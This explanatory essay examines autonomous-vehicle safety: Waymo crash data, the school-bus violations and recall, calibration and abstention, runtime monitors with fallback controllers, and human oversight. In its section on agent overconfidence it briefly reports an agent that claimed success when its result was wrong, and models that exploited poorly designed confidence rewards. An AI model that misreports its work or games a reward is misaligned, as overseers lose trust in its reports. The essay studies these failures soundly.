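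Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims 92% lower. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. Newer cars and their driver assistance therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, but the analysis doesn't compare Waymo with careful drivers separately.

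### Other operators and the federal data

Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. The counts include crashes during supervised driving. They do not show which operator was safest, because only Waymo had published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crash automated vehicles have, rather than the number. It compares 828 reported incidents from 2021 to 2024, across all operators, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of driverless vehicles' crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions used. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path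 was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Human drivers as a group do each equally often. Excluding the dominant operator, the ratio was similar, at 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Unnecessary braking could also lower the ratio, because a car that often brakes for no good reason would be hit from behind more often. The IIHS result is evidence against that explanation for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended at a 40% lower rate than human drivers.

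Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to sort the written crash reports. Damage records identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of them. Operators write these reports, and Jang concludes that their framing influenced the model's classifications, even though the instructions told it to use only the points of contact. A favourable note about a program similarly influenced the verdicts of learned judges of code. For the rear-end result, Jang relied on the damage records instead of the model's classifications.

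An analyst who looks for driverless crashes in the federal data by selecting reports that list no operator gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Towing is also a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies tow even barely damaged cars if they cannot resume driving by themselves.

Empty cars also distort the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In Jang's sample, someone was hurt in 65.6% of the human crashes, 28.1% of the driverless crashes, and 43.8% of the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They probably also account for part of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile, but not for its lower rate of injuring pedestrians.

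IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system could not keep up with a large expansion of automated driving, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Reading each crash report by hand takes too long, and Jang's experience suggests that a language model needs checking before it can be used instead.

### Waymo and the school buses

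When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop and wait.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's school district recorded six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo drove past a bus with its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, describes one from 22 September. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove round the front of it, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

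Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district said Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours.

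Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated the software in all of them between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The report attributes the fault to a conflict between waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The repair stops the software from putting that aim above waiting for the bus, which in a rulebook would mean ranking "wait for a school bus" above "do not obstruct a priority vehicle". Both rules are sensible, and a competent driver knows which one applies without being told.

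This fault cannot explain all the violations, because the first cases in Atlanta came before the August release. Other violations came after the repair. Austin's school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a Waymo that moved through an opposing lane on 19 December as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January the totals had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta. They include a case on 12 January in which a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were inactive.

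On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's document as stating that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the repair, so the repair clearly did not end the violations. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed, however, and the timing of the incidents does not show that it did. The period since the repair is about a year, roughly twice as long as the period from the first recorded violation to the repair, so a majority could fall after it even if the rate had dropped.

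Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the incidents had caused no collisions and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. People often break this law. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo on 12 January. Peña said Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, but his statement included no failure rate per encounter for the cars or for people, so readers cannot use it to check the comparison.

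*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because a citation usually depends on a camera on the bus and on police who act on the recording. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

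### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The girl had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She suffered minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model of a fully attentive human driver, a person would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's reaction probably spared her a worse injury. Waymo says the model has passed peer review, but the company itself applied it to this crash.

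The comparison begins with the car already travelling at 17 mph, whereas NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also covers the car's behaviour before that point. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also investigating whether the car kept to the posted speed limit, though doing so would not by itself show that its speed was suitable.

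A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. Braking removes roughly the same amount of energy over a given distance, and energy depends on the square of speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped a car from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

within the same distance. This is only a rough guide, since a slower car would also have been somewhere else when the child ran out. It does show that a car can react faster than any person and still have approached too fast. In March, Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, had confirmed the speed of 17 mph in its preliminary findings. Those findings do not say whether that speed was appropriate.

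### Why a good crash rate can hide a repeated failure

In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge automated vehicles by millions of miles of data rather than by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He is right about isolated incidents, because a single collision, such as the one in Santa Monica, gives almost no information about how often a fleet crashes.

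The school-bus violations are evidence that cars running the same software can share a fault. Waymo's cars made similar mistakes in two cities over several months, and Waymo traced at least some of them to one change in the code. One human driver's misjudgment of a school bus does not make other drivers more likely to misjudge one, but a fault in a software release may affect every car that runs it, much as every copy of the faulty leap-year function fails in 2100.

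Crash statistics would barely show such a fault. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, a fleet that made 1,000 such passes a year would cause such an injury about once a decade. By comparison, Waymo's cars were involved in about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. The fleet's injury rate would therefore look almost the same even if its cars ignored the law completely. A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars' decisions turn out well on average, but cars with a low crash rate can still repeatedly break one particular rule.

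Testing whether the cars follow that rule requires counting how often it applied. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the violations by the encounters would give a failure rate that anyone could compare between software releases, without waiting for a child to be injured.

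## Estimating uncertainty and handing over to a fallback

A failure rate per encounter would show how often Waymo's cars mishandle school buses, but not whether a particular car is about to do so. A system that could estimate its chance of making a mistake in each case would not have to be right every time, because it could decline the cases it was likely to get wrong. Declining to answer or act because confidence is too low is called *abstention*. Something still has to steer a moving car, so abstention on the road requires a *fallback*, a simpler action or controller that takes over, such as a controlled stop.

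### Measuring calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right about 90% of the time across all the cases where it states 90% confidence.

Suppose a planner attaches a confidence to each of 1,000 planned manoeuvres, and people later decide which plans were good:

| Stated confidence | Plans | Good plans | Share good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
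| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |

This planner is overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to larger groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of cases with similar confidence, $N$ is the total number of cases, acc is the share of right answers in the group, and conf is the group's average confidence. For the planner, the ECE is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.075$.

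A planner can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in choosing which plans to drop. For example, 760 of the 1,000 plans were good, so a planner that gave every plan a confidence of 76% would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better. The planner in the table scores 0.164, and the one that always gives 76% scores 0.182.

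Very high confidence is hard to check. By the same arithmetic as for deaths per mile, it takes about 300 cases without an error to show that 99% confidence is justified, and about 3 million to show the same for 99.9999%.

### When abstaining beats acting

Suppose a right action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of being right, acting earns on average

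$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a success gains 1 point and a mistake loses 1 point, the system should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake loses 99 points, the system should act only when it is more than 99% sure. This rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. A system that was right in only 90% of the cases it rated above 99% would lose an average of 9 points each time it acted.

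Most tests of language models set $c$ at zero, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the same rule, because setting $c = t/(1-t)$ makes $c/(1+c)$ equal to $t$. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (their paper misprints this as 2).

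If the threshold isn't stated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty for mistakes. A model can pass such a test without giving its confidence as a number. Examiners can raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often and makes fewer mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. They accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, since the real harm of a mistake depends on the application. But a team building a safety-critical system can't choose the threshold arbitrarily and has to decide how many unnecessary stops are worth one avoided collision.

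### Output probabilities, internal states and agreement

The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to use its own output. A classifier gives each label a number between 0 and 1, and a language model gives each fragment of text a probability. These numbers are often misleading. A model that reasons at length has usually reached its answer before it writes the final words, so those words get a high probability whether or not the answer is right.

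For agents, which take many steps, output probabilities are a weak guide to success. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) had three small open models solve tasks by running shell commands, database queries and Python code. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, output probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.70. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations at the points where it chose an action, achieved 0.65 to 0.84. However, training the probe requires labelled successes and failures, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same kinds of task.

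Another way to estimate uncertainty is to compare several answers, from different models or from repeated runs of one model. Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the mistakes are independent. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write the same faulty function in each of twenty runs.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that models can agree with each other and still usually be wrong. Before any work began, three models predicted whether they would solve each of 100 coding tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models instead looked for bugs in finished patches before predicting, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

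### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It requires a calibration set of cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and its developers want to be wrong at most 1% of the time. They run it on 999 recorded pedestrians, measure the distance between each predicted and actual position, and take the 990th smallest distance, say 1.4 metres. The car then treats everywhere within 1.4 metres of a predicted position as possibly occupied.

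To see why this works, add the error for a new pedestrian to the other 999. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. In 990 of those places it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error. The circle therefore contains the new pedestrian with a probability of at least 99%. For $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, the general rule is to take the error with rank

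$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule holds for good and bad models alike, but a bad model needs larger circles. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, no finite circle can guarantee a 1% target, because the rule asks for a rank beyond the end of the list. A target of one in a million requires 999,999 cases.

The 99% guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so coverage can be lower in some situations. If 95% of the recorded pedestrians were walking and 5% were running, the circles could contain every walker and miss one runner in five, and the overall error would still be 1%. A child who runs out from behind a parked car belongs to the group with the higher error. Developers can calibrate runners separately if they have enough recordings of them and the car can detect who is running.

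Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, applied conformal calibration to safety predictions for vehicles that a neural network steers from camera images. Their system uses the most recent frames to estimate the probability that a car will stay on its track for a given number of future frames. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars called Donkey Cars. One version predicted safety directly from the images. Another, which did better over long periods, first forecast future images and then used a second network to assess whether the forecast was safe.

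Mao and colleagues also found it easier to predict a calibrated probability than a yes or no far in advance. That makes sense, because when both outcomes are about equally likely, a yes or no will often be wrong, while an estimate of 50% can be accurate. But as small forecasting errors build up, the forecast images look less and less like the ones the judging network was trained on. Mao and colleagues adapt the network to these images without new labels, by adjusting it to give more confident outputs, and report that it stays accurate. With no labels to correct mistakes, this could also make the network more confident in wrong answers.

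### Coding agents predicting their own success

Kaddour and colleagues' main experiment tested whether coding agents can predict their own results. They chose 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each one. A second copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but could not run any code. The table shows average estimates at different stages, next to the share of tasks on which the patches passed the tests:

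| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones. Those made after reading the patch had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, little better than guessing. Estimates made before any work began were slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking patch distracts the models from how hard the task is.

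Prompting models to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch was correct lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For example, one patch was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra field, but it failed the tests. Asked only whether the patch was correct, a model put the probability that it was at 85%. With the bug-hunting prompt, the model identified a later function that would leave the field out of the response, and its estimate was 25%.

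However, the prompt did not always add information. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, by 11 and 12 points. *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve from past estimates to past outcomes, calibrated that model's original estimates much better without a new prompt. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

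Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit judged 27–34% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, and tests that reject correct patches make a model look overconfident. But even if every failure on a broken task were counted as a success, Gemini's success rate would rise only to about 56%, well below its estimate of 77%. For GPT and Claude, that unlikely assumption would close most or all of the gap between estimated and measured success. The broken tests also mislabel some patches, so the true AUROCs may be higher. All three models date from late 2025, and their successors may do better.

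Studies of other tasks have found the same pattern. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business-management software almost always reported success, including when the business result was wrong. The agent got an error message for a malformed command but not for a poor business decision. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that confidence exceeded success for all three prompting methods it tested. It concludes that such scores can rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. A ranking is enough to decide which patches a person should review first, but applying a 99% threshold requires a calibrated probability.

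### Training models to state their confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

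$$a - (q - a)^2$$

When an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model scores highest by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, $p^2$, is larger for better answers, so the model also scores higher by being accurate.

A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. It also rewards honest confidence, but it can score a deliberately wrong answer higher than an honest one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed rewards, and that they lose accuracy mainly on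 harder questions.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. On these questions, the model had an ECE of 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy. Its confidence was much less reliable on six other sets of questions, where the new reward still did better than ordinary training but ECE rose to 0.21.

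An agent needs to predict the result of a series of actions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a related model to state, at every step of a text-based household game, its probability of completing the task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

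The training also improved the ranking. Among the first three steps of each attempt, the tenth in which the model was most confident led to success 56–66% of the time, compared with 49% before training. But when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, there was no clear gain. The model had learned which tasks it would probably fail, but not which of its attempts were going wrong. In a second text game, it did become somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones early on. For driving, recognising a difficult junction would help a car choose another route, but it would not help the car detect that a turn was going badly.

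### Why unfamiliar inputs are the hard case

All these estimators assume that past cases resemble the present one, and this assumption is most likely to fail in the situations where a warning matters most. Platt scaling assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same today as last month, and conformal prediction assumes that the new case could equally well have been one of the calibration cases.

A model's confidence can be high even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A simple classifier computes a score $z$ for one label over another and converts it to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of 3 gives 95%. An input twice as far from the boundary between the labels as any training example might score 6, which gives 99.8%.

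Developers therefore add detectors for unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) studies when such a detector is learnable, meaning that enough training examples will very probably bring its error rate close to the best achievable. The detector trains only on familiar cases, but unfamiliar ones can be almost anything. This resembles Gold's problem of learning from valid examples alone, and Fang similarly proves that learning is impossible in several general settings. For example, if a new kind of object can produce the same image as a familiar one, no detector that relies on the image can separate them. Fang also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, and argues that some practical problems meet them.

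Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples to be enough for every case the theory allows. If the number can vary from case to case, which is called non-uniform learnability, several of the impossible problems become learnable. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies cannot work out in advance how many examples are enough. So the theory allows for good detectors without showing that a particular car has one.

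An input can also look familiar but mean something new. In the traffic break on Interstate 280, the camera images showed patrol cars, stopped traffic and an open stretch of road, all of which a driving system has encountered many times. The reason the road was open was unusual, but a detector for unusual images might not have reacted.

### A monitor, a switch and a simple controller

Since confidence estimates can fail without warning, some engineers want a system's safety to depend on them as little as possible. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes a design that adds three components to the learned system. A *monitor* checks the learned system's output against a few essential safety properties. A *trusted controller* can provide a minimal service that keeps the vehicle safe. A *switch* gives control to the trusted controller when the monitor detects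 a violation, and returns it when the learned system has recovered. Sifakis and Harel contrast this with the older Simplex design, which they say moves to a safe state and shuts down.

Their main reason for checking during operation is that nobody can prepare for every hazard. Engineers of aircraft and factories traditionally list the hazards and build a defence against each one. One list for automated vehicles already contains 176 types of hazard, and new ones keep appearing on the streets. A monitor can react to a dangerously short gap without having to anticipate its cause, whether the learned system misjudged a cyclist or a software update introduced a fault.

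The learned system can remain a black box in this design, but engineers have to build the monitor and the trusted controller from explicit models and validate them. They also have to make the switch early enough. If a car travels at speed $v$, the switch takes $\tau$ seconds and the trusted controller brakes at $b$, the car needs a clear distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 54 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the monitor first detects an obstacle at 40 metres, the switch to the fallback comes too late. Even if the fallback controller works perfectly, the car will still be moving at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

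Bloomfield and Rushby support the same kind of design with their "dependability" perspective. On this view, strong confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and testing cannot make up for this because it would take about a billion hours. They conclude that the safety argument should rely as little as possible on the learned part and instead on guards simple enough for engineers to understand. The opposing "trustworthiness" perspective is that suitable training, analysis and testing can justify some confidence in the learned part itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and expect real systems to combine them.

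Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back, without either having to assess how well the learned software is flying. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of a shared street.

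A city street has no such simple boundary, so Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), propose several layers, as in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. In their example for cars, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. If no other system intervened, a simple emergency brake would detect an unknown obstruction at close range and stop the car abruptly. A second learned system, trained to be cautious, could detect a possible hazard earlier and move the car into another lane. This middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare, not guarantee safety.

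Sifakis and Harel would also replace learned decision-making with explicit models, while keeping neural networks for perception. Engineers could then prove that the decisions are safe whenever the perception is correct. Sifakis and Harel call this relative verification and consider it the best kind available for such a mixed system. The safety of the whole car would still depend on the perception network.

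### Guards that depend on the same perception

A guard that checks a planned path needs data on where people are. If that data comes from the main system's perception, the guard also misses any pedestrian the main system missed. It then approves a path through that pedestrian, no matter how carefully engineers have verified its code.

Perception can fail even when the sensors work, as it did when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road when radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two before settling briefly on a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the software failed to predict her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now combine sensors in better ways, but that nobody knows how to provide strong assurance for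 those methods either.

Giving the guard its own perception system helps, but less than multiplying the two systems' failure rates suggests. Suppose two perception systems each miss something important in one scene in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one scene in 100 million. But suppose all the failures occur in the one scene in 1,000 that is hard to interpret, and each system independently fails in 10% of those scenes. Then both fail in one scene in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test can show that failures are independent, and that developers keep finding new difficult scenes however many they collect.

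A very simple guard can work without machine learning. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can use radar and a model of how the vehicle brakes. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a narrow range, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, but outside that range it may do nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Such a guard also cannot recognise a school bus's stop arm, so it would not have prevented the violations in Atlanta and Austin.

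### When stopping is dangerous

The abstention rule gives abstaining a score of 0, as if it did no harm. That is often nearly true for a coding agent, because the old code keeps running while a person looks at the problem, though leaving a known security fault in place is risky. It is less true on the road, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision and a stopped car can block others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by the city of San Francisco in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services.

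A fallback can also injure someone directly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her for several yards. Cruise later told the federal regulator that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was trying to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but this fallback relied on the car's perception system, which had misidentified what happened.

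The abstention rule can take such risks into account. If abstaining costs $a$ points instead of nothing, acting is better when $p - c(1-p) > -a$, which gives

$$p > \frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

With $c = 99$, a car on a quiet street where stopping carries no penalty should continue only if its confidence is above 99%. In a fast motorway lane where stopping carries a 20-point penalty, the threshold falls to 79%. No fixed threshold is right for both roads, and choosing the right one requires an estimate of how dangerous it would be to stop at that place and time.

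The risk of stopping can also change during a single manoeuvre. Behind the delivery van, waiting does little harm, and the car can use the time to request help from a person. Once the car is beside the van in the oncoming lane, stopping may be more dangerous than completing the pass, so the system's confidence needs to be high enough before the car pulls out.

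## What human oversight adds

Asking a person for help makes a self-driving car safer only if the person's answer is more reliable than what the car would have done on its own. That depends on what the person can see, how long they have to answer, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes as the car. Companies have people oversee learned systems in several ways, and these conditions differ greatly from one way to another.

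### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time available | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every output, like a maintainer who reviews patches | The change, its description and the test results | Minutes to days, shared among all the outputs | Approval becomes routine as the volume grows |
| Monitoring continuously, like a safety driver in a test car | The road, but usually not the car's plans | Often a second or two | Attention drifts because almost nothing happens |
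| Answering when the system asks, like a remote assistant | Whatever the car sends | As long as the car can safely wait | The person misreads the scene, or the car never asks |
| Auditing afterwards, like an analyst who reads driving logs | The decision and its outcome | Days or months | The harm has already happened, or the sample misses the fault |

A system that refers cases to a person must first detect its own uncertainty, usually through an abstention rule. If it is confident but wrong, it does not refer the case.

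Auditors can catch confident mistakes, but only in the cases they examine. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, and raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 30,000. A targeted audit is much more efficient. Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the extended stop arm, so the school district could find Waymo's violations without reading any driving logs.

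### A wrong answer in Austin

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished its recall repair, one of its cars encountered a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB investigators reconstructed the encounter from video. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no median, so traffic in both directions had to wait.

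The Waymo, travelling east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

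The car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have been careless or may have had a poor view of the stop arms, but nobody outside the investigation can yet tell why the error happened. The board's preliminary report does not describe the images the assistant had or how quickly the assistant answered, and the board has not determined a probable cause.

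The car could also have given the answer less weight. The board defines remote assistance as information or advice, and advice can be wrong. Suppose a car is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the odds that the signals are active are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.39$$

or a probability of 28%, which is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children. A second "no" from another assistant would lower it to 0.8%, but only if the two did not share a cause of error, such as the same blurred picture.

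A mistaken "no" could kill a child, while a mistaken "yes" only causes a short wait. A safer procedure would therefore let one person keep the car waiting but require stronger evidence to release it.

We can't estimate how often remote assistants make mistakes from one exchange. However, officials attributed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations that school year to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

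### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why monitoring is so difficult. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to, often because they consider people unreliable. The operator is left with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both.

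Even a motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and the work is hardest. When they do, they need time to work out what the process has been doing. If a machine makes the decisions because it is better or faster at them than people, nobody can check each one as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

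There is some medical evidence for the loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In one, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had an employee at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the employee had been looking down at her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, or about 3.5 metres at 39 mph. The alert came that late partly because Uber had programmed the software to wait a second before reacting to a hazard, to avoid braking for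 false alarms.

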